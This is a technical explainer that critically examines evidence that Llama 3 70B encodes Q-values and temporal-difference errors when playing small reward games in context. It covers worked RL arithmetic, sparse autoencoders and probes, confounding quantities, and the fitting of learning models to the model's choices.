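# Whether language models encode Q-values when they solve small Markov decision processes

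## Q-values, temporal-difference learning and how activations are read

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. A central quantity is the Q-value, which is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. An agent with accurate Q-values can choose well by taking the available action with the largest one. Programmers write many reinforcement-learning programs to compute Q-values explicitly, whereas developers train large language models, which are neural networks, to predict the next piece of text. Yet when a prompt describes a small game with points and lists the results of earlier rounds, some language models choose better as the rounds accumulate. This raises the question of whether the numbers inside the network during the game include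 anything that corresponds to Q-values.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, reported that Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, encodes Q-values when it solves small Markov decision processes. The peer-reviewed version (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) appeared under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Repeating or judging such a test requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and from the study of how neural networks work internally.

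### Markov decision processes and their values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a task defined by states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that still matters.

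This example uses a small game similar to one in the Demircan study. The player first picks Left or Right, which leads to an apple or an orange and earns no points. The player then picks Left or Right again, receives some points, and the episode ends. Picking Left first leads to the apple, and picking Right there earns 8 points, the highest possible score in the game.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's return, G, is the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by the discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay:

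G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 8 that arrives one step late is worth 7.92 now, and one that arrives a hundred steps late is worth about 2.93. Two kinds of value follow from the return, where E stands for the expected value:

V(s) = E[G, starting in s and following π]

Q(s, a) = E[G, starting in s, taking a, and following π afterwards]

The state value (V) is the average of the state's Q-values (Q), weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The difference matters when interpreting a network's activations, because V is one number for the whole state. It measures how well things are going for the agent, but only the differences between Q-values favour one action over another.

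Both quantities are relative to a policy. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states and the maximum over the actions available there. In the game, Right at the apple has a Q-value of 8, and Left at the start has a Q-value of 0 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.92.

### Learning from errors

An agent that knows the rules of an MDP can calculate its Q-values. An agent that does not know them has to estimate, and temporal-difference (TD) learning is one way to do it. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with a better-informed one: the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the state it has just reached. The gap between the two is the TD error, δ. Demircan and colleagues take as their yardstick a version of TD learning with the name Q-learning, in which the error and the update are

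δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update. Because of the maximum, the agent values the next state by the best action there, whichever action it then takes. Q-learning therefore aims to estimate the values of the best policy even while the agent is following a worse one. A state that ends the episode has value 0.

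Let α be 0.1, let γ be 0.99, and let every estimate start at 0. In the first round, the player picks Left, sees the apple, picks Right and gets 8 points. The first step earns nothing and leads to a state whose estimated value is still 0, so the error is 0 and no estimate changes. On the second step, the error is 8 + 0 − 0 = 8, and the estimate for Right at the apple moves to 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. When the player repeats the round, the first step leads to a state with an estimated value of 0.8, so the error is 0 + 0.99 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.792, and the estimate for Left at the start moves to about 0.079. Left earns no points directly, so this increase comes entirely from the estimate for the later state.

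The table continues the arithmetic for a player who makes the same two choices every time.

| Round | TD error, first choice | Q(start, Left) afterwards | TD error, second choice | Q(apple, Right) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.079 | 7.2 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.426 | 0.222 | 6.48 | 2.168 |
| 10 | 3.068 | 2.090 | 3.099 | 5.211 |
| 30 | 1.202 | 6.465 | 0.377 | 7.661 |

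The error at the second choice shrinks throughout. The error at the first choice grows for about ten rounds, as the estimate passed back from the second choice rises, and then shrinks too. Both estimates gradually approach the true values of 7.92 and 8.

Demircan and colleagues used the same discount factor in all their tasks, and the same learning rate in all but one, where it was 0.05. Their learner departs from the plain rule by averaging the TD error over the last four transitions in the two-step game and over the whole history in the other tasks. They argue that a transformer (the type of network behind Llama) can easily take in many past episodes together. The averaging smooths the signal. They chose four transitions because that gave a good fit to both the model's behaviour and its activations. This is reasonable, but it means they partly fitted the learner to the same model they use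 it to assess.

If γ is 0, the error becomes δ = r − Q(s, a), and the agent learns to estimate only the next reward, which is called the myopic value. At the second choice of the game, the myopic value takes the same values as the Q-value (0.8, 1.52 and so on) because no reward comes later. At the first choice it stays at 0, so the two quantities can be told apart only there.

Psychologists know the myopic rule as the Rescorla-Wagner model, a 1972 theory of how animals learn that a cue predicts an outcome. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, explain its central idea: the more unexpected an outcome is, the more it changes the strength of the association. The model accounts for blocking, in which an animal that already predicts food from one cue learns nothing about a second cue that experimenters add later, because the food is no longer surprising.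 But the model does not represent time within a trial. In the 1980s, Sutton and Barto's TD learning extended the rule to events in real time by including the discounted value of later states in the value of the present one.

### Where the numbers are in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3 70B represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers and passes these vectors through 80 blocks, one after another. A block has two parts. Its attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, by way of several units with the name of attention heads, and its feed-forward layer then works on each token's vector separately. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

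x′ = x + Σ h(x)

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Here x is the vector that enters the block, the sum runs over the attention heads h, and m is the feed-forward layer. The running total is called the residual stream. This description comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and the two equations follow the notes on it in *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026). After the last block, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

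The stream at a given block is the sum of contributions from the input and all earlier blocks, and later blocks can use any of them. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers in language models communicate, traces an example in two models, where earlier layers write a feature into a small subspace of the stream and later layers read it from there.

Activations are the numbers in the stream at one token and one block, and an investigator has to choose where to record them. In the two-step game, Demircan and colleagues recorded at the word "pick", just before the action. The network's output there determines the choice, so it is a sensible place to look for action values, if the network has any.

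Demircan and colleagues give two reasons for not correlating each of the 8,192 numbers with a Q-value. Making that many comparisons would reduce the analysis's statistical power, and language models tend to spread a concept over many coordinates, so the vector as a whole could contain a Q-value even if no single coordinate resembles one.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to separate the quantities mixed together in an activation vector. It takes an activation vector h and computes a code z = ReLU(f(h)), where f is a linear layer and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second linear layer, g, then reconstructs the original vector as g(z). Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the code. The penalty drives most entries of z to zero, so the SAE must reconstruct each vector from a few active entries. Each entry is an SAE feature,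 with its own activation at every token. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each block and each task, with either 8,192 or 16,384 features, and found only a few dozen active features in each. The training objective does not include reward or value, so researchers interpret a feature afterwards by finding a quantity that rises and falls with it. Even with only a few dozen active features per block, there are many opportunities across 80 blocks for a feature to match a quantity by chance.

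To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a quantity, such as Q(start, Left). She labels each activation vector h with the quantity's true value at that moment and trains a simple model, the probe, to predict the label from h. The probe is usually linear, with the form w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If it predicts well on runs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might compute the quantity from other information in the activations.

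Demircan and colleagues gave Llama a task without rewards, a random walk over 15 named points grouped into three tightly linked communities. As a probe, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations whether the current point was one of those that connect two communities. They tested it each time on a run left out of training, and because every run reassigned the names, the classifier could not succeed by memorising them. It succeeded from about block 20 onwards, although they point out that the model does not need this information to predict the next token. A probe can therefore find information that the task does not require, so finding Q-values with a probe would not show that the task requires them.

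### Why anyone would look

The practice of looking for TD errors in systems that weren't designed to use them comes from neuroscience. Dudhabhate and Costa describe experiments that Schultz, Dayan and Montague published in 1997, which recorded dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques. Between 55 and 80 per cent of these neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one. The same neurons fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward came. These responses match the positive, negative and zero errors of the TD formula. The cue itself brings no reward, like the first choice in the game, so a positive error there has to come from the value of what follows.

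Later work found a closer match between dopamine responses and TD errors. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, monkeys' dopamine responses in a multi-step task followed the difference between the sum of multiple future rewards and the prediction of that sum. In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate one type of neuron in the nucleus accumbens of mice, which dopamine neurons project to, in seven patterns of pulses and ramps. Dopamine release jumped when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped, roughly as a rate of change would. A TD formula with a discount factor below 1 fitted the responses better than a pure rate of change did.

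Dudhabhate and Costa describe exceptions, including dopamine neurons with no sign of a reward prediction error and dopamine release that rises as an animal approaches a reward it fully predicts. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* (Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum, 2016) reports the result most relevant to language models. In rats, dopamine neurons that signal errors also responded to cues that had never been paired with reward, whose value the animals could only have inferred. Plain TD learning gives such cues no value, so a signal with the form of a TD error can be based on values that plain TD learning did not produce.

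For language models, the other motive is in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model gets better at a reward task by using the history in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Demircan and colleagues cite several earlier demonstrations of it, as well as 2024 work by Wang and others in which simplified transformers learned TD methods after explicit training on reinforcement-learning problems. Finding TD errors in Llama would be more surprising, because its developers trained it to predict text from the internet. Demircan and colleagues hypothesize that TD learning could help with next-token prediction by giving the network a more general model of the task.

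### Three meanings of "encodes Q-values"

The statement that a model encodes Q-values can make at least three claims, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

Saying that a model encodes Q-values can mean that they are *decodable*, so that someone with access to the activations can recover them. A correlation with an SAE feature or an accurate probe supports this if the result holds on new runs, exceeds chance, and is stronger for Q-values than for similar quantities, especially the myopic value.

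"Encode" can mean that the model uses the values, so that its choices depend on them. To test this, the investigator has to intervene, for example by setting a feature to zero while the model runs (a lesion) or by pushing it up or down. She then checks that the choices move as a change in value predicts, and that a similar change to an unrelated feature does not have the same effect. A decodable value may fail this test, because the network could hold a good estimate for the action Left and still choose by repeating whatever it did in the best round so far.

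Finally, it can mean that the values are *TD-learned*, meaning that the model reached them by correcting earlier estimates with TD errors. This is the hardest to show, because other methods produce the same values. In the game, a single round is enough to work out that Left leads to the apple, that Right at the apple gives a reward of 8, and that Left is therefore worth 7.92. An agent that averages the returns it has seen would also estimate 7.92 after the first round, while a TD learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has only reached 0.079 after two. After enough rounds all three methods agree, so a correlation with the final values cannot separate them, and the evidence has to come from how the estimates change from step to step. Good evidence would be activations that track the TD error as it occurs, together with an intervention on those activations that changes later value estimates as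 the update rule predicts. Llama's weights stay fixed throughout, so if it does TD learning, it does so by computing over the history in the prompt.

Demircan and colleagues make all three claims, and the third is in their title. In the rest of the report, "decodable", "used" and "TD-learned" have these meanings.

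## Choosing a task in which Q-values differ from simpler quantities

A feature that correlates with Q-values also correlates with anything else that closely tracks Q-values in the same task. If a feature has correlation r with the Q-value, and a simpler quantity has correlation ρ with the Q-value, then the feature's correlation with the simpler quantity is at least

rρ − √((1 − r²)(1 − ρ²))

If a feature correlates with Q-values at r = 0.9 in a task where closeness to the goal correlates with them at ρ = 0.99, the feature must also correlate with closeness at 0.83 or more. Its correlation with Q-values then gives little reason to think it encodes Q-values rather than closeness. In a task where ρ is 0.5, the same feature's correlation with closeness could be as low as 0.07. The choice of task therefore determines much of what the experiment can show.

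### The Two-Step Task

Demircan and colleagues based their first game on a two-step choice task that Daw and others used in 2011 to study human decisions. The prompt describes the model as an optimal reinforcement learning agent playing a game with two actions, Left and Right. The goal is to get as many points as possible within an episode. The prompt then lists each earlier episode's first pick, the fruit it led to, the second pick and the points. Transitions and rewards are deterministic.

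Llama played 100 independent runs of 30 episodes. A random policy chose the actions in the first 7 episodes of each run to make exploration easier. After that, the experimenters sampled each action from Llama's own probabilities for the two action words, at temperature 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged. If the random policy picks both actions with equal probability, the first 7 episodes miss the best of the game's four paths in about 13 per cent of runs and cover all four in about 51 per cent. In the other 49 per cent or so, Llama has to discover the missing outcomes itself.

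Activations are recorded at the word "pick", which appears twice in each episode. Each run therefore yields 60 activation vectors at each block, for 6,000 in all, including 1,400 from the random episodes.

The paper's descriptions of the task don't fully agree. In the drawing, the final rewards are 0 and 5 in one state and 2 and 8 in the other, but the sample prompt in the appendix shows 6 and 9 points. In the main text, Left leads to the apple, but in the sample prompt beside the drawing it leads to the orange. The text also mentions encouraging Llama to explore early on, but the printed prompt contains no such encouragement. Perhaps the rewards and layout varied between runs, which would be good practice, but Demircan and colleagues do not say so. Anyone repeating the task therefore has to choose these details.

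With the rewards in the drawing and Left leading to the apple, a player who has fully learned the game has these values. The look-up value of an action in a state is 1 if the player took that action there during the best episode so far, which here earned 8 points.

| Choice | Q-value | Myopic value | Look-up value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, Left | 7.92 | 0 | 1 |
| Start, Right | 4.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple, Left | 2 | 2 | 0 |
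| Apple, Right | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Orange, Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange, Right | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The Q-value differs from the myopic value only at the first choice, so only 3,000 of the 6,000 recorded points can help show whether a feature tracks future reward or just the next reward. Reporting the first choices separately is better than reporting a correlation over all the points, which mixes the first choices with the second.

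Pooling the two choices causes another problem. Once a player has settled on Left and then Right, it alternates between the start and the apple. The Q-value of Left alternates between 7.92 and 2, the Q-value of Right between 4.95 and 8, and the myopic value of Right between 0 and 8. Any two series that alternate in step between two fixed values have a correlation of 1 or −1. A feature that only marked whether the current choice was the first or the second would therefore correlate perfectly with all three. Demircan and colleagues plot the Q-value of Left beside a matching feature and explain the late dips in both as visits to a state where Left is the worse action. A feature that only marked the first choice of each episode would also dip at those visits.

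Looking only at first choices removes this problem, but the Q-value of Left at the start hardly changes after learning, which leaves too little variation to measure a correlation. The variation has to come from the learning period or from a change in the game.

The rewards also don't determine which policy's Q-values a feature tracks. The apple has a better best outcome than the orange (8 against 5) and a better average outcome (5 against 2.5), so Left has the higher Q-value at the start under both the best policy and a random policy. If the apple instead offered 0 and 8 and the orange 5 and 6, the two policies would give opposite orderings. The best policy's Q-values would be 7.92 for Left and 5.94 for Right, and the random policy's would be 3.96 and about 5.45.

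### Changing the rewards or the transitions midway

Demircan and colleagues also ran two versions of the game in which either the rewards or the transitions changed partway through a run. They wanted varied data for training their sparse autoencoders, and they expected large TD errors after each change. They trained each autoencoder on 18,000 activation vectors, the number that 100 runs of all three versions would produce. The changed versions also help distinguish Q-values from simpler quantities. The paper does not list the new rewards or transitions, so the numbers below are illustrative.

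Suppose the player has learned the game fully and the reward for Right at the apple then falls from 8 to 1. The Q-learner and the myopic learner both have an error of 1 − 8 = −7 at the second choice. Their errors first differ in the next episode. The Q-learner has by then lowered its estimate for Right at the apple to 7.3, so its error at the first choice is 0.99 × 7.3 − 7.92, or about −0.69, while the myopic learner's is still 0.

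A change of transitions separates the two much better. Suppose Left now leads to the orange. The Q-learner has an error as soon as the orange appears:

0 + 0.99 × 5 − 7.92 = −2.97

The myopic learner expected no points from the first choice and got none, so its error is 0. If the player then picks Right at the orange, the learner expects 5 points and gets 5, so its error is 0 again. A feature that falls when the orange appears therefore does not track the myopic error.

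It could still be tracking surprise at an unexpected word, and the same change in transitions can test this. If a player picks Right and unexpectedly sees the apple, the TD error is 0.99 × 8 − 4.95 = +2.97. Both arrivals are equally unexpected, so a measure of surprise should change in the same direction for both, whereas the TD error has opposite signs.

### What a TD error can mean at the word "pick"

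When Llama processes the word "pick", the prompt doesn't yet contain the action, the reward or the next state. An ordinary learner would need all three to compute the TD error of the coming choice. So a feature that correlates with the TD error at this word must correspond to something else.

It could be the error of the last completed transition. At the second "pick" of an episode, the fruit has just appeared, so the error of the first choice can now be computed. At the first "pick" of an episode, the prompt already includes the previous episode's points, so the error of that episode's last choice can be computed.

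It could also be a forecast. The game is deterministic, so a network that has learned that Left leads to the apple could compare 0.99 times its estimate for the apple with its estimate for Left before taking any action. But this requires knowledge of the transitions, which Q-learning doesn't use, so finding a forecast would be evidence against plain TD learning.

Demircan and colleagues do not specify which transition is the latest one used in the error they assign to each "pick". The choice matters because large and small errors alternate early in a run. The player in the earlier learning example, who picked Left and then Right every time, had successive errors of 7.2, 1.43 and 6.48 in the second and third rounds. Shifting such a series by one step puts the large errors where the small ones were. An investigator should choose the alignment before looking at any correlations.

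Averaging over the last four transitions removes most of this alternation, because each episode has two choices and a window of four always contains two errors from first choices and two from second choices. For the same three moments, the averages of the player's last four errors are 4.00, 4.35 and 3.97. The average then declines slowly, to about 3.2 by round 10 and 0.8 by round 30, and a slow curve like this correlates easily with anything else that drifts over a run.

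Demircan and colleagues plot the error for windows of 1, 4, 10 and the whole history. They chose 4 because it fit Llama well, so a stricter procedure would choose the window on some of the runs and compute the correlations on the others. It would also report the result for a window of 1, because that gives the ordinary TD error.

### The grid world

In the second task, Llama has to predict another agent's next move from that agent's record, instead of playing itself. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 separate Q-learning agents to travel from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5 by 5 grid, moving up, down, left or right. Entering the goal gives +1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives −1. The agents sometimes moved at random to explore, but the rate of random moves fell steadily to zero over the first 15 episodes. After that, each agent always took the move with its highest Q-value.

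The prompt contains a request for the next object in a sequence, a description of the grid and the four moves, and the aim, which is to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The record then lists the agent's coordinates, move and points at every step, and the total at the end of each episode. In the printed sample, an agent that moves left at the edge stays where it is and still loses a point. The sample's two episodes start in different cells, although the main text describes a fixed start.

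The recording point is the word "go", just before the direction, and the analysis covers the first 320 observations from each agent, or 16,000 in all. The Q-values in this task belong to an agent outside Llama, so a correlation would suggest that Llama reconstructs them from the record. It would not show whether Llama would use such values to choose its own moves.

The true values follow from the rewards. One move from the goal, the best action earns +1 and ends the episode, so its Q-value is 1. Two moves away it is −1 + 0.99 × 1 = −0.01, and three moves away it is −1 + 0.99 × (−0.01), or about −1.01. In general, with d moves to go,

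Q = 101 × 0.99^(d−1) − 100

| Moves to the goal | Q-value of the best action | The straight line 2 − d | Myopic value of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.01 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.01 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −2.00 | −2 | −1 |
| 8 | −5.86 | −6 | −1 |

The longest possible distance on this grid is eight moves. The fully learned myopic value takes only two values, so the grid separates it from the Q-value far better than the Two-Step Task does. But the grid barely separates the Q-value from distance. The best action's Q-value is almost a linear function of the number of moves left, with an absolute correlation above 0.999. If the goal is in a corner, the distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical gaps, so a network could match the Q-value to within 0.14 by adding or subtracting the two coordinates printed in the prompt.

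Comparing the actions within a cell doesn't help much either. A move away from the goal has a Q-value about 2 lower than a move towards it, and a move into the wall has a Q-value about 1 lower. These gaps are almost the same in every cell, so knowing the direction of the goal is enough to rank the moves.

A network may also have a map of the grid for reasons unrelated to reward. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) took a transformer trained for in-context reinforcement learning and projected its 512-number state representations onto two dimensions. The representations had no spatial structure when the prompt contained little experience, but they came to reflect the layout of the grid as experience was added, although the training objective didn't require this. Q-value estimates also improve with experience, so a growing correlation between the representations and Q-values could come from the map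 becoming clearer.

### Changes of task that separate the rivals

In the Two-Step Task, the *myopic value* of the first choice is always 0, so any quantity that varies at that choice will outperform it. A fairer test would vary the myopic value and make it higher for the action with the lower Q-value. Suppose Right at the start earned 2 points immediately and Left still earned none. The myopic values would be 0 for Left and 2 for Right, while the Q-values would be 7.92 for Left and 2 + 4.95 = 6.95 for Right. A feature that tracks the value of Right minus the value of Left would then be positive if it encoded myopic values and negative if it encoded Q-values.

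The obvious way to make Q-values differ from *distance to the goal* is to add obstacles. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a 5 by 5 grid, but with blocked cells that the agent discovers as it moves. In some states the agent has to take a detour, and the move that reduces the Manhattan distance (the number of rows plus columns to the goal, ignoring obstacles) is the wrong one. Such states can show that a network represents more than coordinates. But the paper defines the value of a move as the length of the shortest remaining path on the agent's current map, so no result from its grid can separate value from path length.

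Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, placed a locked door between the agent and the goal on a 9 by 9 grid, with a key that the agent must collect first. The agent can enter 39 cells, but there are 142 valid states because the state also depends on whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. Under the rewards of the Demircan grid, a cell three moves from the goal would be worth about −1.01 to an agent with the key. An agent that first needed 10 moves to fetch the key and return would have 13 moves left, and the same cell would be worth about −10.5. A count of the remaining moves can produce this difference, though a location feature can't.

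Value depends on more than path length only when moves have different costs or goals have different rewards. Suppose the agent is two moves from the goal in a straight line, and the cell in between costs 5 points to enter. Going straight has a value of −5 + 0.99 = −4.01. Going around takes four moves and has a value of −2.00, so the longer path is better. Giving two goals different rewards, or changing the goal's reward between runs, would also change the values without changing the distances.

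A reviewer suggested the *look-up value*, and Demircan and colleagues found that its predictions in the original grid world were highly similar to Llama's. The agents' action sequences become more predictable there over time, so remembering the best episode predicts the next move well. They therefore added a 7-by-7 grid, with 49 states instead of 25, and started each episode at a random cell. A single remembered route helps little from a new start, and the look-up model's predictions fell to about chance. They also identified states that an agent had visited before, but in episodes that started elsewhere. The look-up model rates all moves equally in these states, whereas Q-learning can use what it has stored about them from any earlier episode.

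This design is a good way to distinguish Q-values from the look-up value, but it doesn't distinguish them from distance unless the goal also moves between runs. In the Two-Step Task, sending the player to the orange in some late episodes would be a simpler way to separate Q-values from the look-up value. If the best episode went through the apple, the look-up value at the orange is 0 for both actions, but the Q-values are 0 and 5.

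*Action frequency* is harder to remove, because an agent that learns well repeats its best actions. Its count of past Left choices at the start rises along with its Q-value for Left. In the grid world, the two are related even before the agent has learned anything useful, because early estimates reflect little more than how many times the agent has tried each action. If its estimates start at 0 and its learning rate is 0.1, an action that earns −1 and leads to a cell still valued at 0 has an estimate of −0.1 after one try, −0.19 after two and −0.271 after three.

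The remedy is to keep the actions and change the rewards. Demircan and colleagues gave Llama the same action sequences with every reward replaced by a random +1 or −1, and in further controls they removed the rewards or swapped their signs. They also trained a Q-learning agent on the random rewards and used its values for comparison. The comparison is strong because both sets of values come from the same visits to the same cells in the same order, and only the rewards differ. Swapping the signs also separates value from distance. Every move that avoids the goal then earns +1, so an agent does best by never reaching it, and the true Q-value of any such move is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 however far away the goal is. An agent's estimates would still be far from those values after 320 observations, so the comparison should use its current estimates instead of the true Q-values.

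Independent evidence supports using this control. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models five earlier attempts at a programming problem and changed only the rewards attached to them. In 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did better with attempts and their true rewards than with no earlier attempts. True rewards also beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those 147 combinations. Each problem takes a single action, writing the program, so the experiment provides no evidence about future reward. It still shows that a model can improve when scored attempts are added to its prompt while hardly depending on the scores.

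*Time elapsed* correlates with Q-values when learning is gradual. In the earlier learning example, the player's estimate for Right at the apple has a correlation of 0.93 with the round number over 30 rounds, and the prompt prints the episode number at the start of every episode. Changing the rewards or transitions during a run weakens this correlation, because a value can then fall while the episode number keeps rising. This works best if the change comes at a different episode in each run and sometimes raises the value instead of lowering it. Otherwise, a feature that follows the usual course of a run could still match the Q-values.

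Each of these changes makes the task harder to learn, and a model that cannot learn a task is unlikely to encode its Q-values. On the grid with hidden obstacles, Luo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached the goal in 12.64 per cent of episodes and the 32-billion-parameter version in 58.14 per cent. Adding obstacles, keys, moving goals and mid-run changes all at once may produce a task that in theory distinguishes Q-values from every simpler quantity, but that the model plays no better than chance. It is safer to use several small variants, each designed to rule out one or two of those quantities, and to check how well the model plays each one before recording activations.

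## Checking whether the model's choices follow Q-learning

An investigator should examine a model's choices before searching its activations, because a representation of value explains little about a model whose choices don't depend on value. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) found a similar case in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*. They had language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones, and scored each element for "empowerment", roughly the number of further discoveries it makes possible. In Llama 3.1 70B, an SAE feature in block 72 correlated with empowerment at 0.55, yet empowerment had almost no influence on which elements the model picked. Someone who saw only the correlation might have concluded that the model was planning ahead.

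### Fitting a learning model to choices

Q-learning produces values, so comparing it with a model's behaviour requires a rule that turns values into choice probabilities. The usual rule is the softmax, which for two actions is

P(Left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(s, Left) − Q(s, Right)]))

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the values control the choice. At β = 0 the learner picks either action with equal probability, and at a very large β it always takes the action with the higher value.

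The investigator takes the learner through the same history that the language model saw. At each choice she notes the probability the learner gave to the action the model then took, and combines these into a negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −Σ ln P(action taken)

Lower is better. A coin toss adds ln 2, or 0.693, per choice, and a confident wrong prediction adds much more.

In the first worked example, the player has picked Left and then Right for two rounds. The Q-learner values Left at the start at 0.079 and Right at 0. With β at 1, it gives Left a probability of 0.52, so a third Left adds 0.65 to its score. A learner that looks ahead, using the fact that Left leads to the apple, values Left at 0.99 × 1.52, or about 1.50. It gives Left a probability of 0.82, so a third Left adds only 0.20. If the model picks Right instead, the Q-learner's score rises by 0.73 and the other learner's by 1.71.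 Over thousands of choices, these differences show which learner predicts the model better.

Fitting means finding the learning rate and β that give the lowest NLL. Extra parameters improve the fit to the data used for tuning, so it is better to fit on some runs and score on others. Each rival learner also needs its own β, because with a shared β, a learner whose values range from 0 to 1 would appear to choose more randomly than one whose values range from 0 to 8.

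The learner that best fits a language model's choices may still describe them poorly. Researchers can check this by having the fitted learner play the game and comparing its play with the model's. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports this check for several models in a strategic game. Under ordinary prompts, reinforcement learning fit the choices of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best, but the simulated learners generally did not reproduce measures such as how often those models switched and how much they earned. Demircan and colleagues report no such simulation for the Two-Step Task.

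### Llama's choices in the Two-Step Task

Llama 3 70B earned significantly more than chance and often learned the best policy, while the 8B version stayed roughly at chance. With the rewards in the paper's drawing, a random player averages 3.75 points per episode and a perfect one earns 8. A player who picks the first action at random and then always takes the better second action averages 6.5, so a model can beat chance by a wide margin without estimating future reward.

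Demircan and colleagues infer from the two Llama models that this ability emerges with scale. Their replications complicate this inference, because Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B both played worse than Llama 3 70B, although the Qwen model is slightly larger. The reinforcement-learning models also predicted Gemma's and Qwen's choices less well, yet the correlations between these two models' SAE features and Q-values were similar to Llama's. Such correlations can evidently occur in a model that plays badly, so they can't explain on their own why Llama plays well.

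Demircan and colleagues compared how well three learners describe Llama's choices. Q-learning had an NLL of 2729, and the myopic learner had 2864. The third learner, a repetition model, had 5745. It predicts each action from how often Llama had already picked it in that state. These totals are hard to interpret without the number of choices, which the paper doesn't give. Without the seven random episodes, each of the 100 runs has 23 episodes of two choices, for a total of 4,600 choices, and a coin toss would have an NLL of 3188. With those episodes, there are 6,000 choices, and a coin toss would have an NLL of 4159. The table converts each total into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the learner gave to the actions taken.

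| Learner | NLL | Mean probability if 4,600 choices | Mean probability if 6,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2729 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Myopic | 2864 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Repetition | 5745 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Coin toss | 3188 or 4159 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On either count, Q-learning is only slightly ahead of the myopic learner. Its lead has to come from the first choice of each episode, the only place where the two learners' values differ. The myopic learner values both actions there at 0, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. If the two learners have the same β, Q-learning's lead of 135 comes from the 2,300 first choices that Llama made freely. That is 0.059 per choice, enough to raise the mean probability from 0.50 to about 0.53. Separate values of β would make that mean somewhat higher.

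The improvement may be this small because Llama's first choices were close to random, or because Llama chose well by a method that Q-learning predicts badly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Q-learner takes many episodes to pass a reward back to the first choice, so it would lag behind a model that read from the prompt which first choice led to 8 points. Separate scores for first and second choices in each episode would help distinguish these explanations.

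The paired test across runs gives t(99) = −3.40 and p = 0.001, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead averages 1.35 per run but varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 4.0 implied by the t-value. If the differences are roughly normal, the myopic learner did better in more than a third of the runs. All 100 runs also come from a single model with the same kind of prompt, so the test supports a claim about new runs of Llama but not about other models.

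The repetition model's score of 5745 doesn't rule out that Llama tends to repeat its actions. Any softmax learner matches a coin toss when β is 0, so one that scores far worse than a coin toss cannot have had a freely fitted β. If the repetition model put raw counts through a softmax with β at 1, an action that Llama had taken 12 times against 4 would get a probability of 0.9997, and choosing the other action once would add 8 to the score. A weaker tendency to repeat could fit much better. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to Q-learning, because pretrained language models tend to repeat themselves.

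They also left out a learner that looks ahead, although such learners are standard in research on human two-step choices. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common version, in which the value of a first choice is a weighted mixture:

Q = w × Q(look-ahead) + (1 − w) × Q(TD)

At w = 0 the learner uses only TD learning, and at w = 1 it works out the first choice from the known transitions and its second-stage values. Fitting w to Llama's choices would test whether they look TD-learned. Beating the myopic learner doesn't test this. Runs where the transitions change midway would be the most useful, because a learner that looks ahead can change its first choice as soon as it sees the new transitions.

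Llama's own probabilities would make all these comparisons more informative. The experimenters sampled each action from these probabilities, so they could compute the NLL of a perfect predictor and measure how much of the gap between random guessing and perfect prediction Q-learning closes.

### Llama's predictions of another agent's moves

In the grid world, the model does well if it gives a high probability to the next move of a separate Q-learning agent. Llama's predictions improved as the record of the agent's play grew. Llama could have been imitating the agent, so Demircan and colleagues repeated the test with the same moves and different rewards.

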